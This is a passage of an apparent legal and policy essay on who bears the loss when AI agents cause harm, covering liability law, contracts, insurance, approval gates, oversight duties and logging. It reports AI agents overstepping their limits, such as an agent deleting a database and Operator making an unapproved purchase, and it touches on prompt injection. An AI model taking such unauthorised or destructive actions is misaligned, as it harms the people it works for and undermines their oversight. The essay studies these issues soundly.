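A company counts as the manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else develop it, or sells it under its own name. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the product's manufacturer agreed to its inclusion. In the paper case, the software company would be the manufacturer of the purchasing agent, and the model developer could be liable as the maker of a component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised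 representative, and sometimes against the company that stored and shipped the product.

A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. EU or national safety rules may define what counts as substantial. Where they don't, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and create a new danger or increase the existing risk.

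Under this definition, an employer that deploys a purchasing agent and connects it to shared files has probably not modified it substantially, because the software company expects customers to connect their files, but one that retrains the agent to control factory machinery probably has. Developers who advertise an agent for almost any task will find it hard to argue that a customer's use was unforeseen. Developers also can't escape liability for a defect because it appeared after the sale, if it came from an update or another change within their control.

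If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A company still owes the full amount if a third party contributed to the damage. Contracts can't limit the victim's rights, but a manufacturer that uses a small supplier's software as a component may agree not to seek reimbursement from that supplier. The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case.

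The firm in the paper case still could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but not property used only for work or data used even partly for work. A family could claim for photographs an AI agent deleted, but a company that lost its accounts the same way would have to rely on contract or national tort law. The European Commission also proposed common rules to help victims of AI prove fault, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

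### Bills that would put more of the loss on developers

The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. Josh Hawley, one of its sponsors, said that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and asked why AI should be different (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)).

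*Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary by Durbin and Hawley, describes a bill that would make developers liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. Deployers would be treated as developers only if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could then seek indemnity. If the developer was in court and solvent, the judge would dismiss a deployer that had neither substantially modified nor intentionally misused the system.

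In the paper case, the employer's only fault was giving the agent too much access, so it might avoid liability under the bill even though the jury thought it was 60% at fault. The firm could still sue the employer for ordinary negligence under state law where that didn't conflict with the bill. Making the deployer liable in place of a missing developer would help victims of foreign software, but a small business could owe a very large sum for a defect it had no way of finding, and its claim for indemnity would be worthless.

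Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would sometimes let a jury infer a defect from the type of accident, without proof of what went wrong. This would help victims who can't inspect a model. The bill would also cover harm from before its enactment, and Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this raises concerns about fairness and due process.

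Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act specifically addresses harm done by AI agents. Nicholas Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Unlike the Hawley-Murphy bill, it would not excuse a developer that had taken reasonable care. Victims could therefore recover damages even when everybody was careful, which negligence law doesn't allow, and would be spared the expense of arguing about industry standards. The main objection is that developers don't choose what an agent can access. If the developer always pays, an employer has less reason to keep a purchasing agent away from shared files. Requiring careless deployers to contribute to the damages would partly restore that incentive.

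In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, presents a model bill for much larger disasters. The bill would make developers strictly liable if a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations caused a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The developers involved would be jointly and severally liable, and would divide the cost according to how much each had contributed. Deployers and users would be exempt from this strict liability, but not from existing claims such as negligence.

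Like Gabriel Weil, the institute compares advanced AI to blasting. It also argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few laboratories hold the evidence. Its bill would create a sharp cutoff, so victims of a $900 million accident would have to prove fault but victims of a $1 billion accident wouldn't. Strict liability also doesn't guarantee payment. A catastrophe could cost more than even a very large company owns, and joint and several liability helps only if another developer in the chain can pay.

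### Proposals that leave more of it with others

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in 2025, would protect an AI developer from civil suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used its model in serving a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish specified information about the model's design and limits. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct, NBC News reports. Lummis's office argued that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained professionals are using their tools.

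The idea has a precedent in drug law, where a manufacturer that properly warns the prescribing doctor often has no separate duty to warn the patient. It suits a lawyer who can look up a citation before filing it, but it suits an AI agent less well because the agent may act before the professional has seen anything to check. The shield would not affect the paper case, since an employee who buys paper is not serving a client as a licensed professional.

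Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. Like the White House, he prefers existing liability law to new rules. General rules on negligence and product liability can adapt to technology that legislators didn't foresee, while a detailed statute might be out of date within a year.

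But under current law, a plaintiff usually has to prove carelessness or a defect to hold a creator liable, and a jury can put most of the blame on the deployer. In a several-only state, the developer in the paper case would pay 30% of the loss. Bessent's description is closer to Trahan's draft than to the law the administration wants to keep.

### What supplier contracts do with the loss

Companies can use contracts to redistribute the loss between themselves without waiting for Congress. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's commercial terms limited most liability on both sides to the customer's fees for the previous 12 months and excluded indirect losses. Anthropic also promised to defend paying customers against claims that their authorised use of its models infringed intellectual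 property. That kind of promise might cover a suit by the supplier in the paper case over the copied photographs, but it would not cover a claim by the firm with the lost folder.

If the software company used a similar cap and the employer paid it $500 a month, the employer could recover at most $6,000 of the $200,000, which is less than under the $10,000 indemnity. Large customers can often negotiate a higher cap, but small ones usually have to accept the standard terms.

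Such terms bind only the parties that agreed to them. A law firm quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) says they "do not bind consumers or regulators", and adds that courts may look closely at disclaimers by a company that designed or controlled the agent. Many courts also refuse to enforce a liability cap after gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. The AI LEAD Act would strike out terms that unreasonably limit liability for harm caused by AI. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void clauses that make others indemnify the developer of an advanced model.

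### What insurance leaves out

The employer's ordinary liability insurance would probably not pay for the deleted folder, whether an AI agent or an employee had deleted it. Most US businesses have commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage that they cause to others. Under the standard wording, which Insurance Services Office drafts and many US insurers use, electronic data is not tangible property, and a separate exclusion applies to damages from its loss. The employer would need a cyber policy or one for professional errors, and would have to check that the policy covered other people's data.

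In January 2026 Insurance Services Office introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, such as defamation, that arise out of generative AI. It defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code, which would probably include an AI agent built on a language model. If such an agent sent a warehouse forklift into a visitor, the insurer could refuse a claim it would have paid if an employee had been driving. The employer could argue that the accident arose from the forklift's brakes, and courts usually read an unclear exclusion against the insurer.

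The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional services. It applies to almost any actual or alleged use of AI. Other insurers see an opportunity to sell AI coverage. Yao notes that a Munich Re subsidiary announced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026, and suggests that insurers could charge less for agents with better safeguards.

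If the employer has no insurance and few assets, the firm again faces an insolvent deployer. In a state with only several liability, the firm would lose $120,000 unless it had insured its own data.

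## Designing human oversight under these rules

A developer that expects to pay 30% of the losses its AI agent causes has less reason to prevent them than one that expects to pay all of them. Liability rules therefore affect how companies build AI agents, including how much they leave for people to check. A company can reduce its liability by making accidents rarer, but making someone else look responsible is sometimes cheaper.

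### What each rule rewards

If the last human to act is responsible, developers gain by making the user act last. Suppose the purchasing agent in the paper case stops to ask, "Save the supplier's catalogue?", and the employee clicks yes. Under the button test from *Cartoon Network*, the employee has probably made the copy. But the question doesn't protect the supplier if the employee clicks yes to everything.

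An employee's click to approve an action can also reduce the developer's share of a loss. In the earlier example, the jury put 30% of the fault for the loss of the $200,000 folder on the software company and 10% on the employee. Suppose the product had asked before deleting the folder, in technical language the employee didn't understand, and the jury had shifted 20 points of fault from the company to the employee for approving. In a several-only state, the company would owe $20,000 instead of $60,000 for the same lost files.

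*Amazon v. Perplexity* treated the shopper as the person who entered Amazon's computers, which gives developers a reason to route an agent's actions through the user's device. Three days after the ruling, the law firm Wilson Sonsini advised companies to "avoid direct connections between their own computer systems and the third-party websites" that their agents visit. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) likewise tells developers that the hacking statutes are less of a concern if the user's device remains the point of contact. Both firms warn that this approach is not a general protection. Wilson Sonsini says a website could still sue for trespass to chattels, interference with business relationships or violation of the federal ban on circumventing copyright protections.

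The advice is about liability, and the design it favours, an agent working in the user's own browser, may be less safe. Such an agent may be able to reach every account the user is logged in to, so a prompt injection attack could expose the user's email as well as the shop account. An agent on a separate virtual computer can start with none of those logins. However, people may find it easier to watch and interrupt an agent that works in front of them.

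Other rules base liability on the right to control, which gives companies a reason to give up control. A company is vicariously liable for copyright infringement only if it can supervise the infringer, and Cooley warns that a company with more control over its agent might itself be found to have accessed a website. A developer could respond by removing its own ability to pause customers' agents. If a faulty update then made those agents delete files, the developer could not stop them.

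Online services faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material that it had not reviewed and had no reason to know about. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, largely because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, partly to let services remove offensive posts without becoming liable for the rest. Developers have no comparable federal protection for supervising AI agents. Negligence law still gives them a reason to keep a stop control, because a jury can find that giving one up was careless.

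Rules that base liability on what a company knew give it a reason not to look for problems. Suppose the software company runs 10,000 test tasks and its agent deletes a shared folder in four of them. The company then has a document showing that such deletions were foreseeable. If it had never run the tests, a plaintiff would have to prove that a reasonable company would have done so. That gets easier once competitors test routinely, so ignorance is a poor long-term defence to negligence. Ignorance is a better defence where a rule requires actual knowledge, although courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. *Cox v. Sony* reduced this incentive in copyright, since a provider is no longer liable merely for knowing that customers infringe. The same incentive affects which records a company keeps.

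Under a negligence rule, companies have an incentive to take precautions that a court can see. A company can easily show a jury an approval prompt, but it would find it much harder to prove that extra training made an agent less likely to delete things, or that it turned down risky customers. Under strict liability, the company pays for accidents however careful it looked, so it has an incentive to do anything that reduces harm. This incentive works only if victims can bring claims and the company can pay them.

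### What an approval gate is worth

Suppose an approval gate costs $30,000 and cuts the chance of a $1 million loss from 10% to 4%. The expected loss falls from $100,000 to $40,000. Because that $60,000 reduction is more than the gate costs, a company that left it out would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula.

The formula counts everybody's losses, but a company deciding what to build mostly counts its own. If the developer will bear 30% of any loss, with or without the gate, the gate saves it only $18,000. It will not spend $30,000 to save $18,000. The break-even share is the one at which the developer's saving equals the cost:

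share × $60,000 = $30,000, so share = 50%

A developer that expects to bear less than half of the losses will leave the gate out, even though building it would produce a net gain of $30,000 across all parties.

This assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays its share however careful it was. Under negligence, building the gate might free the developer from liability altogether. It would then save 30% of the full $100,000, or $30,000, and just break even. Negligence can therefore give a stronger incentive than strict liability when a developer bears only part of the loss. But if victims could prove in only half of the cases that the developer should have built the gate and didn't, the saving would fall to $15,000 and the developer would again leave it out.

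The deployer, which bears the other 70% in this example, could solve the problem by agreeing in the contract to pay the developer more to build the gate. The gate saves the deployer $42,000, and the developer needs only $12,000 more to make building it worthwhile, so any extra payment between those amounts leaves both better off. But the deployer would agree to this only if it knew about the risk, and a small business buying a purchasing agent on standard terms probably doesn't. A deployer that expects to escape liability for harm to strangers also has little reason to pay.

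In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For the deleted folder, that might be the employer, which could have taken a few minutes to remove the agent's access to shared files. But a developer with a thousand customers can build one gate for all of them at $30 per customer, and is more likely to know that its agent sometimes deletes things. The cheapest avoider also varies with the harm. The employer knows best how much paper it needs, but only the model developer can change how the model is trained.

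None of this works on a company that can't pay. If a developer is liable for the whole $1 million but owns only $300,000, an accident costs it at most $300,000. Cutting the chance of an accident by six percentage points then saves it an expected $18,000, the same as if it were liable for only 30% of the damage. The gate would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $500,000 to lose. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive if insurers charged less for agents with effective gates.

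### How carefully people approve

The calculation assumed that the gate would prevent six out of ten losses. Whether a real gate does so depends on the person approving. Anthropic has published detailed figures about Claude Code, its coding agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds results from later in 2026.

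| Measure | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% | Claude Code users |
| Proposed plans that users reject | 39% | Claude Code users |
| Dangerous commands that people refused in a test | 13.6% | 1,053 paid testers, one dangerous command each |
| Sessions in which users approve everything automatically | About 20% for newer users, over 40% after 750 sessions | People who signed up after September 19, 2025 |
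| Median time the agent works before it stops | About 45 seconds | Interactive Claude Code sessions |
| Same, for the longest 0.1% of turns | From under 25 minutes to over 45 | The same sessions, autumn 2025 to January 2026 |

The 97% figure proves little on its own, because a perfectly careful person would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The test is better evidence. While professional testers worked on a coding task, the study replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

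If an approval gate caught only 13.6% of dangerous actions, it would cut a 10% chance of a $1 million loss to about 8.6%. That would reduce the expected loss by $13,600, less than half of what the gate costs. A developer might still find the gate worth building if the user's approval shifted enough of the legal responsibility to the user.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 89% of them, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six commands that the check had let through, so adding the testers to the check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

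There are several reasons for caution. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose company depends on a database. The 89% figure does not show how often the check would block something harmless. Anthropic also sells the product and wanted to justify removing the prompts, which it removed by default for many customers in August 2026. It does have some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen differently for riskier work.

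An automated check also removes the human click that a court might attribute the result to. A developer worried only about the button test would keep the prompts, even if they caught far fewer dangerous commands. Anthropic's decision suggests that convenience and productivity can outweigh the legal incentive to keep them.

The figures on running time don't directly measure neglect, since an agent may work for 45 minutes while its user watches. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and experienced users interrupted more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that people are moving from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong, and that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. That is plausible for code that someone can fix later, but less reassuring for a payment or a deletion,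 which may be complete before anyone notices.

The same study looked at 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude made these classifications, and the data covers only one model developer. Almost half of the actions came from software engineering, so the figures for shopping or hiring agents could be quite different.

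### The person who takes the blame

People who approve an agent's actions without really controlling them may still get blamed when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator closest to the accident takes the blame, which protects the technological system.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident much worse, and the press blamed human error. But other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored recurring problems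 with the filters that clogged and set off the accident.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for not dealing with people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually does the job. The driver was partly at fault, and Elish's argument is strongest against treating that fault as the whole explanation.

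In US tort law, a careless approval should rarely excuse the developer completely. If a developer relies mainly on approval prompts for safety, the obvious risk is that people will approve actions without checking them, and Anthropic's figures would make it hard for the developer to call this unforeseeable. The approval can still affect each party's share of fault, as the driver's inattention did in the Tesla case.

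The concept does not show that human checks are useless. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions under which a person can reduce risk:

- The person can change what the system does or what results from it.
- The person knows enough about the situation to recognise the danger and what would avert it.
- The person is in control of their own actions, and not exhausted or too bored to concentrate.
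- The person wants to do the job properly.

A stop button that doesn't work, which Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", fails the first condition. A prompt that shows an unreadable command fails the second, and the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon may fail the third. Sterz and colleagues describe the research on human oversight as mixed. People often trust automated systems too much or overrule them when the systems are right, but operators have also caught machines' errors. One promising method lets software decide alone when its confidence is high, and otherwise gives a person a short list of possible answers. People choosing from such a list have made more accurate decisions on some tasks.

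Claude Code's users also rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans appear less often and describe the whole job, so users have more time and information to judge them. Many of the rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, since a programmer may prefer another approach, but they show that the same users can exercise judgment when the decision matters.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

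European law regulates oversight directly. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign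 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties would cover an AI agent that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. They would probably not cover the purchasing agent in the paper case, since buying stationery is not a high-risk use.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where staffing, time pressure and training all affect it. Awareness may not help much either, because someone can know about automation bias and still approve the fiftieth prompt without reading it.

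Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty will be hard to enforce. To prove that people relied too much on a system, a regulator needs to know what they should have decided, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Overreliance is easier to prove for some AI agents, because a company can insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous command, as Anthropic's study did, and count how many people approve it. Laux and Ruschemeier want future technical standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. A standard could require tests like the one in Anthropic's study.

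Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment postponed its original start date of August 2, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and on August 2, 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

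Regulators are the Act's main enforcers, but the Act may also affect who pays an injured person. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. Article 14 could well count as such a requirement. A provider whose stop button failed would then have to prove its product was not defective.

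### Which actions to gate

A designer first has to choose which actions need a person's consent. Asking about every action is easy to defend in court but, judging by Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, works badly in practice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Some then turn off the permission checks. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with these checks bypassed.

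It makes more sense to require human approval based on an action's consequences. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer leaves three or four agents working at once but reviews anything that affects other teams. The purchasing agent could browse catalogues freely but stop for approval before spending more than $5,000, deleting a file it had not created, or sending company data to an outsider. A designer can also forbid some actions altogether. Claude Code's automated check is designed never to approve sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to do that has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally, so there is little doubt about whose act it was.

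Approval gates can fail because the agent does not recognise that it has reached one. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built in a safeguard that required consent for purchases (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). A limit enforced by the payment system would have been more reliable because it would not have depended on the model's judgment.

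Causation is easy to prove when an agent has no approval gate. If a gate exists but doesn't work, the plaintiff can instead argue that the developer evidently knew about the risk and thought asking for approval was feasible. The dispute will then be about why the safeguard failed.

### Who approves

The user is usually the easiest person to ask, but may not be the right one. The employee who ordered paper can confirm the brand and quantity, but may have no authority to spend $50,000 and no idea what is in another firm's folder. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what the person asked needs: permission to intervene, relevant skills, a correct understanding of the situation and willingness to act.

 

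When several people share the job, they also have to coordinate, or each may assume that somebody else has checked.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. The chart shows who is senior, but not whether they have the time or training to judge what an agent is about to do.

The choice of approver can decide who is bound. If a manager with authority to spend $50,000 approves the paper order, the employer has authorised it and would struggle to claim it was a mistake. If the employee approves it, the employer can still argue that the employee lacked authority, though the supplier may be able to rely on the employee's apparent authority. In tort, the employer is usually liable for an employee's careless approval, so a deployer does little to reduce its liability by giving the job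 to an untrained junior. The junior may also be named in the lawsuit, which is Elish's concern.

### What the approver sees

An approval is a real decision only if the person understands what will happen. Most people can't tell what they are approving from a prompt that shows a deletion command and a string of characters. They have a reason to stop if the prompt instead reads "This will permanently erase the customer database and its backups." *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats the interface as a way to support both knowledge and motivation, since a person who has to stay alert also needs to stay engaged in the work.

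A clear summary can still be wrong. If the model that plans the deletion also describes it, one misunderstanding can affect both the plan and the description, and an attacker who has hijacked the agent might influence the wording. It is safer for ordinary software to determine the basic facts, such as the number of files, their owner and the price, and display them next to the model's explanation.

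The screen may also hide the influence of shadow principals. If the agent hid every seller that doesn't pay its developer, a shopper who approves one of three kettles has had little choice.

The more a person knows when they approve an agent's action, the more the approval counts against them. Suppose the purchasing agent displays the message "This supplier forbids AI agents. Continue?" and the employee clicks yes. The employee can no longer claim not to have known about the ban, so the visit looks deliberate. The software company can't claim ignorance either, because its product detected the ban and offered to continue. A developer worried about liability might therefore prefer a vague prompt, but that would also make it easier for a plaintiff to argue that the user never really agreed.

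### How to stop and undo

A stop button helps only if someone can press it in time, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. Stopping an agent can also cause damage, for example if it has paid for an order but not yet entered the delivery address, or if its sub-agents continue after it has halted. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends that people be able to intervene without ending the whole process, so that the AI system can resume afterwards. People may be more willing to interrupt an agent if doing so doesn't throw away its work.

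Undoing an action doesn't require anyone to watch it happen. Suppose the developer spends the same $30,000 to keep deleted files for 30 days, which reduces a $1 million loss to $100,000. The expected loss then falls from $100,000 to $10,000. This saves $90,000, compared with $60,000 for the approval gate, so the share of the loss the developer must bear to break even falls from a half to a third. A developer bearing 30% would still leave it out, because it would save them $27,000, slightly less than it costs.

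A gate is most useful for actions that cannot be undone. Nobody can make a stranger forget a leaked customer list, and a supplier may have shipped the paper before anyone notices the order. These actions are few enough that a person might read each request.

The power to stop or reverse an agent also brings some responsibility. A deployer that sees files disappearing and does nothing will probably bear a larger share of the fault, and a victim who could easily have restored the files may recover less in damages. Keeping a remote stop control gives a developer more control over the agent, which could count against the developer under the access and agency rules. But in a negligence case, a developer without one would have to explain why it sold software it could not stop. If the deleted folder had been recoverable for 30 days, a $200,000 claim would probably have shrunk to the cost of a few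 hours' disruption.

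## Keeping logs that can show whose act it was

If nobody can restore the deleted folder in the paper case, the firm that owned it has to find out what happened. At first the firm knows only that its files are gone, which an employee, a hacker or a failed disk could have caused as easily as an AI agent. The best evidence is probably a log, a stored record of the AI agent's instructions, permissions, actions and approvals, but the firm may want to sue the companies that hold that log.

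Suppose the purchasing agent's log shows that the employee asked for paper at 9:02 and set a $5,000 limit. At 9:05 the agent tried to save a supplier's catalogue and ran out of storage. A second later it deleted the folder, using a permission the employer's IT manager had granted in March, and no approval prompt appeared. These entries would let the firm's lawyer point to the permission and the missing prompt, and identify the company behind each.

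### Which record answers which question

| Record | What it helps to decide | Who usually holds it | Who often can't get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's exact instruction | Whether the user chose the work that the AI agent copied (volitional conduct) | User and product developer | Copyright owner |
| Which machine sent each request | Who accessed a computer | The website, and whoever runs the AI agent | The user. The website can't see what lies behind the sending machine |
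| Permissions and spending limits | Whether the AI agent stayed within its authority | Deployer | Seller |
| Warnings, test results and earlier failures | Whether the harm was foreseeable | Model developer and product developer | Deployer and victim |
| What an approver saw, and for how long | Whether the approver was at fault | Product developer | The approver, and often the employer |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and settings, with the date of each change | How to divide the loss | Each company, for its own part | Everyone else |

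A log needs to include the user's exact words. Perplexity's defence, for example, depends on whether the user named an article or just asked for the news, and an entry that reads "user requested news content" could describe either request.

A website can record the internet address that contacted it, but not whether a person or a remote server chose the click. This is why Amazon wanted Perplexity to change Comet's user-agent string. Without a signal like that, a website operator has to sue before it can get the developer's records.

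Records of warnings will probably matter in a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). Evidence of what the company knew is mostly in internal test results and messages, which outsiders can't see until a court orders their release.

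When a person approves an action, the log should store the text on the screen and how long the person took, because people approve nearly everything and a record of the click is not enough. IAPP adds that a company should be able to document details such as the approver's name, their authority to decide and the events that should have made them step in.

The versions matter because experts may later want to rerun a task many times to find out whether a warning in the system prompt would have prevented a deletion. They can do this only if they know which model and prompt were in use that day, and if the developer has kept a copy of the model, even after retiring it.

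Several companies may each hold some of the relevant records; four were involved in the PocketOS deletion. These records are much easier to combine if every company attaches the same task number to its entries and keeps its clock accurate. The PocketOS deletion was so fast that a ten-second difference between two clocks could make it appear to come before the command.

### Why a company may prefer not to log

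A company's log can help the person suing it. For example, a victim with a $1 million claim might win 30% of the time without a log but 50% of the time with one, because the log records what the company did wrong.

| Situation | Victim's chance of winning | Company's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| No log, and the court draws no conclusion from that | 30% | $300,000 |
| A log that helps the victim | 50% | $500,000 |
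| No log, and the court holds its absence against the company | 80% | $800,000 |
| A log that clears the company | 10% | $100,000 |

In the first two rows, keeping the log costs the company an expected $200,000. If a missing log raises the victim's chance of winning to 80%, keeping it saves the company an expected $300,000.

Usually the company can't be sure how a court will react to a missing log. If *q* is the probability that the court holds it against the company, the victim's chance without a log is 30% + *q* × 50%. This equals the 50% chance with a log when *q* is 40%. A company that expects *q* to be lower than 40% is therefore better off without a log.

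The calculation assumes that the accident has already happened, that the victim wins either everything or nothing, and that storage and lawyers cost nothing. It also assumes that the log helps the victim, but a log might instead show that a user ordered the deletion and dismissed two warnings. If that cuts the victim's chance of winning from 30% to 10%, the log reduces the company's expected loss by $200,000.

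A company has to set up logging before it knows which kind of accident it will have. With these figures and no penalty for missing logs, the company should keep logs if it expects them to clear it more than half the time. Careful companies are therefore more likely to want logs than careless ones, so a company that kept none may arouse suspicion even where the law doesn't penalize it.

Unlike the cost of running an approval gate, the $200,000 is mostly a loss that an unfavourable log moves from the victim to the company that caused it. When a company saves that money by having no records, society gains nothing and loses the chance to learn from the accident. Few companies would keep no logs, because engineers need them to fix their products. They are more likely to keep logs only briefly, or to leave out the entries that lawyers find most useful.

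### Missing evidence in US courts

A US plaintiff normally has to file a lawsuit before demanding a company's records, and the complaint has to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. That is a serious obstacle for someone who doesn't know that an AI agent was involved. If the case gets past that stage, it moves to discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, where each side can demand data that is relevant and proportionate to what is at stake. Each side can also subpoena companies outside the lawsuit, so the firm with the lost folder could sue only the employer and still seek the model developer's records.

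Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records it should have kept for a current or foreseeable lawsuit, and the lost records can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing records. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or enter judgment against that party, only if it intended to deprive the other side of them.

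The harsher measures can decide a case. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2004), a discrimination case decided under earlier rules, bank employees deleted emails after the bank's lawyers told them not to. The judge let the jury infer that the missing emails would have hurt the bank, and the jury awarded Laura Zubulake about $29 million.

The 80% row in the table therefore describes a company that destroys its log after the accident to keep it from the victim. Rule 37(e) doesn't require anyone to create a log. A company that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days has usually done nothing wrong, unless it had reason to expect a lawsuit within that time. For a company that never logs, *q* is close to zero, and US procedure leaves it with much of its incentive not to keep logs. Carelessness can still be expensive. Tesla had to pay for the recovery of its crash data.

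A victim can't easily sue over the missing log. The folder would have been lost whether or not the software recorded the deletion, so the missing log was not a but-for cause of the harm. The victim has a better argument if live monitoring of the log would have stopped the agent in time.

### Disclosure and retention in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), reduces what a company can gain by withholding a log. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help a family given thousands of lines of machine output. A defendant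 can obtain evidence from the claimant in the same way.

If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. Unlike the harsher US measures, this presumption doesn't require proof that the defendant meant to hide anything. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. The defendant can rebut both presumptions.

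Article 9 applies only to evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company might answer that it can't disclose a log it never kept. Two other parts of Article 10 make that answer less useful. If a claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect because the technology is complex, but shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one. Courts must also presume a defect in products that break mandatory safety requirements. This presumption may also apply, since the directive's preamble specifically mentions products that lack the legally required means of logging their operation.

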